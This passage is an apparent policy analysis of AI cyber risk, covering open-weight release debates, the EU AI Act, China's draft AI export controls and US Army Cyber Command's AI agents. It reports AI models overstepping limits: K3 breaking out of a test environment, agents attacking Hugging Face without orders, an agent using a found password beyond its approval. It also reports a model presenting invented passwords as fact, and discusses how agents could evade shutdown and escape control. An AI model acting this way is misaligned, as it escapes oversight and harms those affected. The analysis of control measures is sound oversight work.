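In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security specialist Joshua Saxe (2026) wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models. He concedes that this can "give attackers more capability in the shadows", but he thinks leaving the open-weight market to Chinese companies is much more dangerous, because much of the software in democratic countries could end up depending on models that China's government indirectly controls and that run commands on production servers.

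Saxe also expects defenders to gain more from AI than attackers do, because there are many more of them, they have more computing power, and they can check their software before anyone attacks it. Skilled attackers, he argues, can already get into almost any organisation by traditional means, so AI adds less for them. He points out that tools for AI-written deception have been widely available for years without transforming crime. Stopping the spread of these models would require cooperation between the United States and China, and he sees no prospect of that.

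Saxe's concern about dependence on China is a good reason to publish a competitive general-purpose model, but a weaker reason to publish one that excels at writing exploits, since a company choosing a model to run its servers rarely needs that skill. An American developer could remove cyber material from the training data and still offer an alternative to K3, though the model would lose some of the defensive uses that Saxe also values.

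His comparison of attackers and defenders leaves out less skilled attackers. An elite team may gain little from K3, but a criminal who previously could not get past the first machine may gain a lot. Happe and colleagues argue that if a tool lowers the barrier to malicious use much more than it helps defence, its makers should withhold it. Defenders' larger numbers also help only where defenders act. A volunteer project that takes months to patch a flaw gets little protection from the chips that large companies own.

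In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike reported attacks in 14 countries that used a DeepSeek model, which is evidence that openly available models are already being misused. The number of countries does not show how much the model helped the attackers, or whether they would have succeeded with ordinary tools. Before that report, Woodward and Rogoyski found that the AI-run campaigns observed up to then had exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Their finding supports Saxe's advice to put most effort into fixing those weaknesses, whatever happens to the weights.

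The case for withholding weights is that a developer cannot undo publication if the danger turns out to be large. If it waits and the danger turns out to be small, it loses some months of benefit but can still publish. AISI adds that the lag between closed and open models gives defenders who have the best closed models time to prepare, and every early release of a strong open model shortens that time.

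Saxe replies that attackers already have open models only a few months behind, which they can train further in hacking, so withholding one more model would hinder them little. This argument is weaker the more a new model outperforms those already available. K3 outperformed earlier open-weight models by a moderate margin on the tests that AISI and CAISI ran.

Withholding weights also hurts defenders whom closed models refuse to help. In July, Hugging Face was investigating a break-in and tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team used GLM-5.2 on its own machines, as Commey recounts. Running the model locally also kept the evidence and the stolen credentials away from outside companies. A closed-model developer could meet this need with an emergency service for verified investigators,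 or by giving vetted organisations a private copy of the model. Either would have to be set up before the emergency, and neither would help a victim whom the developer had not approved.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Moonshot's decision was subject to at least one law outside China, the European Union's AI Act, which applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act imposes extra duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, but the European Commission can also designate models below that figure.

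K3 probably exceeds the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per token of text for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses to process that token. Irregular puts K3's active parameters at 104 billion, so training on about 16 trillion tokens would reach the threshold. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a much smaller model from 2025, on 15.5 trillion.

The provider of such a model has to notify the Commission, test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties are the same for open and closed models. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators, giving information to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. These exemptions do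 not apply to models with systemic risk. K3 might not have qualified for them in any case, because the Commission's guidelines do not count a licence as free and open-source if some commercial users need a separate agreement.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how a provider can meet these duties. It lists cyber offence as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, alongside loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code covers models that make large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks much easier to carry out or much more damaging. Signatories must decide before release whether the risk is acceptable. Their tests must draw out as much of the model's ability as realistic attackers could, which for an open-weight model should include retraining it. The code's examples of precautions include filtering the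 training data and not publishing the weights at first. It covers most of the choices Moonshot faced but does not prescribe any of them. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, six days after Moonshot published K3's weights. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a closed model, these powers resemble those the US government used in June, except that the criteria are published and the decision can be challenged in court. For an open-weight model, a recall can do little more than remove the files from the provider's own pages. The Commission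 can best reduce the danger before publication, but the Act does not require providers to wait for its approval.

The Act also excludes AI systems that are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. Moonshot cannot rely on this exclusion for K3, because it offered the model to everyone. But an army that downloads K3 and builds a purely military system with it can rely on the exclusion, and the Act then does not limit how the army uses that system.

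## China's draft export controls on AI

The European Commission can fine Moonshot after it publishes a dangerous model, but China's government is better placed to stop a Chinese company from publishing one. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed requiring a licence to send the weights of the largest Chinese models abroad and banning exports of some AI hacking technology (商务部, 2026, Announcement 48).

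### The proposal and the registration duty

China keeps a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Companies may not export a prohibited technology and need a licence to export a restricted one. Announcement 48 would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Of the AI technologies, 6 would be prohibited and 17 restricted, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

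The public could comment until 15 November, and China seems not to have published a final catalogue by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), published on 1 December, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, both still describe a draft, although the firms may have written them before the consultation closed.

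One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect immediately. Anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies must first register the export with the commerce ministry, giving the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. The requirement applies to selling a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and any change that puts its owner under foreign control. It also covers exports already under way, and the ministry can add other cases.

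ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found no interim register accompanying any earlier revision of the catalogue. It connects the rule on foreign control to Manus, a Chinese startup that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed through a security review of the investment. Under the new rules, they could require an export licence for a similar deal.

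Registration is a much weaker control than licensing. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that the proposed bans are not yet in force. For now, a company could export even a technology on the proposed banned list after registering, unless the existing catalogue or another law prevents it.

### The entries on hacking

Two of the AI entries directly concern hacking. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the commerce ministry's answers to reporters, which name both. The draft would prohibit exports of "AI-driven malicious code generation and mutation technology" (a close translation), where mutation means rewriting malicious code so that defensive software no longer detects it. It would restrict exports of "AI-assisted vulnerability discovery technology".

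The difference between "driven" and "assisted" may matter, because the ministry's spokesperson also describes the prohibited technology in the same answers as "autonomously" driven by AI. The prohibition might not cover a tool that helps a human programmer write malicious code one piece at a time.

According to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the ban also covers adaptive evasion of defences. It applies only to technology that meets specified thresholds and could attack critical information infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The annex's entry on vulnerability discovery also has benchmarks, but Akin gives no figures for either entry.

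Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that the draft requires a licence for vulnerability discovery instead of banning it because it serves both defence and attack. Neither entry's name mentions exploits, which come between finding a flaw and deploying malicious code. Both penetration testers and criminals write exploits, so officials could plausibly put exploit development under either entry. The choice matters because a model's ability to write exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting Mythos Preview.

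It is also unclear how the ban would apply to a general-purpose model. If it covers any model that can write sufficiently advanced malicious code, it could stop a company from exporting its flagship model. If it covers only purpose-built tools, it would miss the models that matter most. The Wassenaar control on specially designed intrusion software probably would have missed Fable 5 for the same reason. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that a system's category may depend on whether its main purpose is a sensitive one, which favours the narrower interpretation.

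The ban restricts only exports, so a Chinese company could still supply such technology to China's intelligence services. The ministry says it is worried that "non-state actors or malicious entities" might obtain the technology.

### What the model thresholds measure

Most large models would come under a different entry, which requires a licence to export a model's core technology. This includes its weights, source code and architecture, and methods for training it or running it faster. The entry applies to any model that meets at least one of three thresholds. ChinaTalk checked them against Chinese models as of 20 October:

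| Threshold | Released Chinese models that met it | Does it measure cyber ability? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 operations of training compute | None, by estimate | No |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | No |
| A place in the world's top ten | Unclear, because the draft names no ranking body | Only if the ranking does |

The first threshold is ten times the EU's figure for presuming systemic risk. It matches the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in a Californian law, SB 53. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

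K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, easily exceeds the second threshold. Like many Chinese models, it uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, which keeps training compute low for its size. ChinaTalk therefore considers parameter count a much better guide to China's leading models than training compute, but notes that a developer could build a model just under the limit. More models will probably still exceed the limit. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

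Compute and size are only loosely related to hacking ability, though they tend to rise with general ability, which helps with hacking. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short cyber tasks. Attackers used a DeepSeek model in the attacks that CrowdStrike reported in 14 countries. According to ChinaTalk, neither Z.AI nor DeepSeek has a model above 2 trillion parameters, so both models fall below the two numerical thresholds.

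The top-ten threshold could cover models capable of offensive cyber operations. It counts public rankings by "mainstream" testing organisations and industry platforms, Chinese or foreign, at the time of export. The rankings may concern overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or something else. A model might therefore need a licence because it ranked in the top ten for hacking skill, or because it did so for safety. Because ranks are relative, a Chinese model could match Mythos Preview at hacking and still miss the top ten for that skill if ten foreign models were better.

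Training data can also bring a model under the controls. For models offered as services, the draft would ban exports of those trained on China's "core data" and require a licence for those trained on "important data", which is broadly information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that a model's weights could need a licence even if the data never left China. The exceptions include models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, subject to further conditions. These rules protect Chinese secrets and are not directly related to a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

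### What counts as an export

The ministry's spokesperson said the main question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. For a model that needs a licence, the answers published by IT之家 imply the following:

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreign customers use the model through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other software) | No export of the model |
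| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | An export, which may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | An export that needs a licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | An export, which may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Supplies weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The draft focuses on who ends up holding the model, whereas the US order on Fable 5 treated remote use as an export. Distinguishing between the two is sensible for cyber security, but remote access still carries risks. The GTG-1002 operators used Claude as a service, and the ministry's explanation includes no requirement for Chinese providers to watch for similar misuse.

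The spokesperson described the exclusion for remote access while discussing models in the restricted category, so it is unclear whether selling foreigners remote access to a prohibited malicious-code tool would count as an export. The ministry also excludes "lightweight" versions that run on a customer's own device, even though the customer receives the weights. Those versions are probably less capable, but the ministry did not specify in its answers how small they must be.

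### Automatic licences for open weights

If the draft had been in force in July, Moonshot would probably have needed a licence to publish K3's weights. The spokesperson said open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, which would generally let a company export as soon as it filed. Once the weights were public, they would fall outside the controls, so nobody would need a licence to pass them on.

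Whether this would restrain a developer depends on what officials can do after it files. If they must grant the licence, the government only learns that a release is coming. If they can delay or refuse it, they could test a dangerous model before publication, while a restriction can still work. Akin notes that the ministry has not released all the details. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, also found the practical meaning unclear. Colville warned that the rules could delay or prevent partnerships in which foreign cloud companies host the strongest Chinese open-weight models.

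The exemption for public technology may even speed up some releases. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

Automatic licences would be available only for restricted technologies. A developer that feared its model might fall under the ban on malicious-code technology could not rely on an automatic licence, so it would have a strong reason to weaken the model's offensive abilities before publishing it.

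### What developers changed

Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson report that several Chinese companies had made changes of this kind by mid-November. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month. Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, although earlier Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world. Z.AI reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights.

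Ding and Anderson present the reductions as following the government's proposal, but the timing supports this only in part. Z.AI published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft. Tencent and Moonshot released their models within weeks of the draft, leaving little time to retrain a large model. The companies may have known about the proposal in advance, since the ministry says it consulted major companies before publishing it.

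The companies also had other reasons to act, and the draft probably reinforced a change that had already begun. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities would become strong enough to do real harm. Moonshot had seen K3 break out of a test environment run by AISI, and US developers had already restricted their strongest models. The draft explains Alibaba's decision least well, because an automatic licence might have let it publish the weights anyway. Keeping the weights private also stops competitors from hosting the model and taking Alibaba's customers.

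The size of the reductions is also uncertain. Ding and Anderson cite no independent test of them in Hy4 or K3.1 Pro, and Moonshot's figures for K3.1 Pro show only a modest drop. An outside tester would need to compare each modified model with its unmodified version and, if the weights are open, try retraining the modified model for hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive cyber material from training balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no current method eliminates the risk.

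### Security or control of valuable technology

The ministry says the controls will prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The bans on malicious-code technology and on certain ways of modifying germs fit this explanation well, as does the licence requirement for vulnerability discovery.

Much of the rest looks more like an effort to keep valuable technology in China. The AI entries also include chip design and methods for coordinating clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, and the other sectors include solar cells. ChinaTalk writes that in recent years the catalogue has mainly listed technologies that give China leverage over other countries, such as rare earth processing. The government added algorithms in 2020, after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's US business. Even *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for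 export controls* (2026), from the state-run Global Times, cites analysts who say such updates are meant to keep core technologies from leaving the country as well as to protect national security.

Chinese leaders may see less difference between these motives than foreign analysts do. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping, China's president, described protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security. Charles Li of TeamT5, an organisation that tracks cyber activity in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards its models' cyber abilities as strategic assets. On that view, a model good at hacking is a danger if criminals obtain it, but also an advantage the government wants to keep.

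Open release has won Chinese companies users around the world, and an automatic licence for open weights would preserve that advantage while letting the government see which models are leaving. This treatment is hard to explain by fear of misuse or a desire to hoard technology alone, because it would let companies publish dangerous models and give away China's best ones. The model thresholds seem designed mainly to give Beijing this information and some control over its most valuable models. Security is a more convincing explanation for the two hacking entries.

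### The channel for AI incidents

Export controls cannot help two governments work out who is behind an attack. According to Axios, the United States announced on 25 September, after Trump met Xi, that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI. The next exchange was due by November.

The channel was apparently not yet working in mid-October. In a story carried by Boston 25 News on 16 October, the Associated Press reported that the two countries were making progress on a way to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

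Such a channel would be most useful for attacks that neither government ordered. If a Chinese company's agents escaped from a test and broke into an American power company, a quick message from Beijing could identify the source and make Washington less likely to mistake the accident for a state attack. This would work only if the company quickly reported the accident to Beijing and Washington believed the message. The channel would do little about a campaign like GTG-1002, if Anthropic was right to attribute it to the Chinese state, because a government has no reason to report an operation it sponsored.

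## US Army Cyber Command's agents and the military chain of command

The United States also runs offensive cyber operations, through its intelligence agencies and a military headquarters, U.S. Cyber Command. A soldier who breaks into a foreign network needs an order that traces back to the secretary of defense or the president. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War, but the statutes keep the older name.) In April 2026 Army Cyber Command, which supplies the Army's share of Cyber Command's forces, began training AI agents for jobs that people do in such operations. An agent here is a model in a harness that works through multi-step tasks on its own. The approval rules depend on operators recognizing when an order no longer fits the situation.

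### One operation from proposal to notice

Much of the procedure is classified, but laws, testimony and former officials' accounts show its outline. Suppose hackers in a foreign army are stealing the shipping schedules of American forces in the Middle East. They work from a rented server in a country uninvolved in the dispute, and the same server hosts a dental clinic's appointment system. An Army cyber team proposes to enter the server and delete the hackers' tools.

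The team writes a concept of operations, which describes the target, the intended effect and the risks. The full template is not public, but Section 395 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a law on notifying Congress, indicates what planners must assess. It refers to ratings for collateral effects (here, damage to the clinic), intelligence gained or lost, the chance of political retaliation, and the chance that the target detects an operation meant to stay hidden.

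An intelligence review considers what information the United States would lose by carrying out the operation. American spies may already be reading the hackers' files on that server, and deleting the tools would warn the hackers. The NSA often has the most to lose, and one officer, General Joshua Rudd, leads both the NSA and Cyber Command. Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, told senators that holding both posts lets him make decisions "at the speed of war". It also leaves the NSA without a separate director to object when its interests conflict with Cyber Command's.

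Military lawyers also review the plan. Gary Corn, a former general counsel of Cyber Command, said in CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops* (2022) that the Defense Department checks every proposed operation for compliance with the law. Its legal opinions on particular operations are generally classified. The military also reviews the legality of cyber tools it intends to use as weapons. Section 396 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the secretary of defense to send Congress the combined results of those reviews every quarter.

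The planners then consult other agencies. The State Department may want to tell the third country that American forces are about to enter a server on its territory. A warning would show respect for that country's sovereignty, but someone there might pass it to the hackers.

The president, the secretary or an officer with delegated authority approves the operation, depending on its risks. The exact thresholds are classified. The order then goes through Cyber Command to the Army headquarters that runs such operations for regional commanders. The department's civilian head of cyber policy is not in this chain of command. Sutton, who holds that post, explained in *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton* (2026) that she oversees policy and the command's readiness and equipment, but not its operations.

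The operators enter the server, confirm that they have the right machine, delete the tools and check that the clinic's system still works. Their detailed orders, including when they must stop and ask, are classified.

The secretary must notify the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive operation. An operation is sensitive if it targets a country or foreign terrorist organization with which American forces are not in publicly acknowledged hostilities, and any of the four ratings is medium or high. It is also sensitive if it does more collateral damage than planners estimated, or if the secretary thinks Congress should hear about it. The committees hear about other operations in a quarterly briefing. Because the written notice arrives afterwards, the committees cannot use it to stop an operation, but they can question officials,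 cut funds or change the law.

### Memorandum 13 and the delegation of authority

Section 394, the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, allows the secretary to conduct operations like this one "when appropriately authorized". It leaves open who may authorise which operation. President Trump addressed that in August 2018 in National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, whose text is classified.

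*President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lin, 2022) compares Memorandum 13 with President Obama's 2012 directive, which Edward Snowden leaked. Obama's directive required agencies, including Defense and State, to reach a consensus. Memorandum 13 lets the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive operations. The holder of that authority can make coordination and approval decisions that the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior security officials, would otherwise have made. The best-known use of the memorandum, according to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*, was the disruption of internet access at a Russian troll farm in 2018.

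Supporters of delegation argue that operations otherwise come too late. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser at the time, wrote that the process had been "frozen solid". Corn told CyberScoop that making the council decide each case would defeat the purpose of delegating. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, replied that speed is only one consideration. The third country may resent the intrusion even if it succeeds, and other states can claim a right to do whatever the United States does. Daniel wanted review to become broader and more senior as the diplomatic risk or likely damage increased.

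The original policy let the Pentagon override a State Department objection without explanation and without the White House knowing, according to a Washington Post report that Lin describes. President Biden's officials tried to change this, and in November 2022 a revised version was awaiting his signature. CyberScoop reported that it would have given the White House details of plans well in advance and created a "documented dispute resolution process", while leaving the Pentagon most of its powers.

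The policy may have changed again since. Defense One (2025) reported that Sutton told senators in May 2025 that the Pentagon needed to re-evaluate the memorandum. Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, a digest of another outlet's report, lists a re-examination among the administration's plans. Outsiders therefore cannot be sure which version governs operations today.

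Some delegation is unavoidable. Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, 25% more than the year before, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). That is about 22 missions a day, though Rudd did not break down the total, and it probably includes a great deal of defensive work. Lin accepts that most offensive operations are too minor to need the president's approval. He would require it for those likely to have strategic consequences, such as any that could affect an adversary's control of its nuclear weapons, and he wanted the government to publish more about which operations need presidential approval.

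### Military and intelligence authority

If the NSA entered the same server to read the stolen schedules, it would be collecting foreign intelligence under a different authority. In *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd*, Rudd explained that the NSA's director does this work under the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence. The intelligence committees of Congress oversee it. When Cyber Command deletes the tools, it acts under the military chain of command, and the armed services committees oversee it.

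A third category is covert action, in which the government tries to influence events abroad without revealing its role. The president must approve each covert action in a written finding and report it to the intelligence committees. Traditional military activities are exempt, and section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code counts clandestine military cyber operations among them. The server operation therefore needs no finding, even if the government never intends to admit it. The Record's *DOD cyber policy nominee vows to ‘revaluate’ offensive cyber guardrails* reports that Sutton wanted to reassess this law too.

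On a server, spying and disruption may differ by a single command. People can check that they have the right approval before moving an operation from one authority to the other. An agent with permission to read files would need a safeguard in its software to stop it from deleting them. This will matter more as Cyber Command and the NSA, which had access to Mythos Preview by the spring, adopt the same models. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* describes a joint task force, first reported by Politico, that is studying how to run commercial models safely on both organisations' most secret networks.

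### Task Force Lexington

Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, described the Army's agents at a conference in Washington on 12 October. According to MeriTalk (2026), Task Force Lexington started in April with agents for a few roles, such as data engineers and exploitation analysts, who study how to get into a target's systems. It has since mapped out a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents. Such teams defend networks, but Eubank said the command also uses agents in missions that "attack the network".

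The Army trains each agent for one job in its human cyber force. TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces* reports that an agent must qualify for the job under standards similar to those for people before it gets a mission. If it makes a mistake, staff correct its approach and retrain it. The task force has only about ten people.

Every team of agents checks in daily with a human team, which reviews its work. A governance board inside the command decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, according to Ceder, a reporter for Military Times. Eubank expects the agents to gain independence gradually as they prove themselves. He said, "All work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop," and added, "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf."

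These statements come from the command itself, and the accounts of them include no outside evaluation, error rates, criteria for the board's decisions or examples of an agent taking part in a real attack. "Human in the loop" can mean that a person approves each action in advance, or only that a person reads the results at the end of the day. The daily check-ins suggest that the weaker meaning applies to at least some tasks. Daily review is reasonable for sorting data, but during an intrusion an agent could take many actions before anyone reviewed them.

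Speed makes review harder. Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. This was a single example and may not be typical. At that rate, an agent does about three months of human work between daily checks. If checking the work takes a tenth of the officer's roughly 130 working days, one reviewer needs 13 days to check what the agent did in two. The whole job then takes 15 days, which is about nine times faster than before instead of 65 times. The command can keep more of the speed only by adding reviewers, checking a sample or letting other software do the checking.

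Cyber Command as a whole has made similar promises. Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, its chief AI officer, said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) that the command would "never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". He also said it was building systems that let operators switch between models from any supplier, including open-weight models from China. Switching protects the command if a supplier withdraws, but it complicates the Army's idea of qualifying an agent for a job. Riegler and colleagues argued that a test result applies only to the model and harness tested. An agent that qualified with one model should therefore have to requalify with another. A foreign model may also contain hidden behaviour that an ordinary job test would miss.

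Officials also differ in how much they expect AI to do. Sutton told Congress in April that AI would automate work "in lower risk areas" so that people could concentrate on specialised skills. A week later Rudd said Cyber Command was already using AI for tasks including exploitation, manoeuvre, and command and control, some of which are among the riskiest parts of an operation.

### When the agent chooses the steps

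A commander approves a plan, but an agent works out many of the steps as it goes. Suppose an agent is deleting the tools from the rented server when it finds a password for the foreign army's headquarters network. Using the password would start a much larger operation, in another country and with a greater risk of retaliation. A trained operator would stop and ask. An agent told to end the thefts might use the password because that is the most effective way to do so, and it could be inside the headquarters network before anyone read its log.

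The original approval would not cover this. The officer who approved the work on the server may have had authority only because the expected risks were low. Once those risks change, the decision may belong to the secretary or the president. The law on notifying Congress covers operations that do more damage than expected, but it applies only after the damage has happened.

The command can turn part of an approved plan into technical limits, such as which addresses an agent can reach, which commands it can run and when it has access. If the harness or the network enforces these limits, they hold even when the model reasons badly. In the example, a list of permitted addresses would keep the agent out of the headquarters.

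Such limits cannot replace all of an operator's judgement. The clinic's appointment system is on the same server, so its address is on the permitted list. If the hackers have hidden their tools among the clinic's files, the agent has to work out which files it can safely delete. The command could require a person to approve every deletion, but the agent would then lose some of the speed that made it attractive.

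Automatic action is easier to justify on the Army's own network, where the Army knows what the machines do and can reverse many mistakes, such as disconnecting the wrong laptop. MeriTalk reported that Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, told the same conference about Project Griffin, which is meant to respond to intruders automatically within limits that a human operator sets. The Army also has less choice about speed when it defends. TechRadar reported that Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, a senior Army staff officer, said adversaries act at machine speed while the Army still defends its network at human speed. An attacker can usually choose when to begin, so an offensive operation often leaves more time for a person to decide.

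### What Directive 3000.09 leaves out

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, would seem the obvious place for rules on such agents. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the weapons undergo realistic testing. Many also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

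The department excluded autonomous cyber capabilities from the first version of the directive in 2012 and kept the exclusion when it rewrote the policy in January 2023. The directive's requirements could therefore apply to a drone that selects and bombs a power station's control room, but not to an agent that selects the same room and disables it through the network.

The approval process and the legal reviews still apply to cyber agents. Novotny told Axios that existing military rules govern the risk of hitting civilian systems. He said the command knows in advance about places such as hospitals and schools and tests whether a model does what it should. His argument is legally sound, since attacking a hospital does not become lawful because software chose the target. But rules for conducting an operation do not specify how much testing an agent needs or who must approve its general use,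 which Directive 3000.09 does specify for other weapons. The Army's governance board seems to fill part of this gap, but it means that a command that wants the speed is judging its own agents.

### The law of armed conflict and command responsibility

In an armed conflict, distinction requires forces to attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Commanders must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target, and call off an attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

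States disagree about when a cyber operation counts as an attack under these rules. Some require physical damage or injury, while others include a serious loss of function. Under the first definition, erasing the clinic's appointments might not be an attack. Many operations take place outside armed conflict, where these rules do not strictly apply. Pentagon policy still requires forces to follow the basic principles of the law of war in all military operations.

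An agent might help with distinction because it can check what thousands of machines do, which a small team cannot. But it can also present false results as fact, as Claude did when it invented passwords for the operators of GTG-1002. Proportionality is harder to delegate because it requires someone to weigh harm to civilians against a military gain. A commander can make that judgement for an approved plan, but that judgement doesn't cover a different target the agent finds along the way.

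Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for war crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine does not fit an agent well because software cannot form criminal intent, so there may be no crime by a subordinate for the commander to answer for. A court martial also cannot punish an agent or deter the next one. Retraining the agent may correct the fault, but it does not hold anyone to account.

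The accountability gap is narrower than it appears. Commanders remain responsible for their own orders, and one who knowingly releases an agent that cannot tell a clinic from a barracks may commit a crime directly. The military can also remove or discipline a careless officer without proving a war crime. The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever tools they use. Honest mistakes by human soldiers often don't lead to criminal convictions either.

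It may be difficult to establish who made the mistake. If an agent wrecks the clinic's records, the fault might lie with the company that trained the model, the task force that qualified the agent, the board that let it work unsupervised or the officer who used it that day. Each could reasonably have relied on the others. Investigators would need the agent's logs, the exact version of the model and harness, its test results and the board's reasons. An officer who had seen a high error rate in the test results could not claim that the failure was unforeseeable. The command could also name one officer who answers for each agent's use in an operation.

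### How a state could lose control of an agent

A more capable agent might keep operating after its commanders want it to stop. No public evidence suggests that the Army's agents could do this. They would have to find computers to run on, avoid detection and recover from attempts to shut them down without human help. But models are improving quickly, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July without orders.

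Operators could lose control of an agent in several ways. It might pursue its goal in ways they never intended, such as by spreading from a military network into hospitals that use the same software. An adversary might capture the channel that carries its orders, or plant false information that redirects it against its owner. Agents from different units or allied countries might also meet in one network and react to each other, causing outages that none would have caused alone.

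Software simpler than AI agents has already spread beyond its targets. Stuxnet, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges but also spread to computers in several other countries. NotPetya, which Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, was aimed mainly at Ukraine in 2017 but caused billions of dollars of damage worldwide. Both programs could only follow instructions written in advance, whereas an agent could look for another method if defenders blocked its first.

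Secrecy gives states a reason to loosen control. Each message between an agent and its operators gives the target a chance to detect and trace the operation. An agent that works for weeks inside a foreign network without contacting anyone is harder to find, but its operators cannot see what it is doing or tell it to stop.

The safest arrangement keeps the model on the operator's computers and sends only individual commands to the target. Operators can then end the operation by cutting the connection, and the enemy cannot capture the weights. If the whole agent has to run inside the target's network, its builders can add an expiry time, a separate program that monitors for unexpected behaviour, and a remote shutdown. These protections are weaker because they run on someone else's machine, where the agent may be able to alter them. Such an operation should require approval at a much higher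 level than one that keeps the model on the operator's computers, even if the target is the same. Lin's proposal to require the president's approval for anything that could affect nuclear command systems would be especially valuable here, since an accident involving those systems might leave very little time to explain it.

### British and Chinese arrangements

Britain's National Cyber Force, set up in 2020, combines staff from the armed forces, the Defence Ministry's science laboratory, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the foreign intelligence service MI6. Its April 2023 paper, *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*, commits it to operations that are accountable, precise and calibrated. Accountable operations are lawful, with ministers answering for the force and Parliament overseeing it. Precise operations have carefully chosen targets and timing, and calibrated ones follow an assessment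 of their likely effects, including the risk of escalation.

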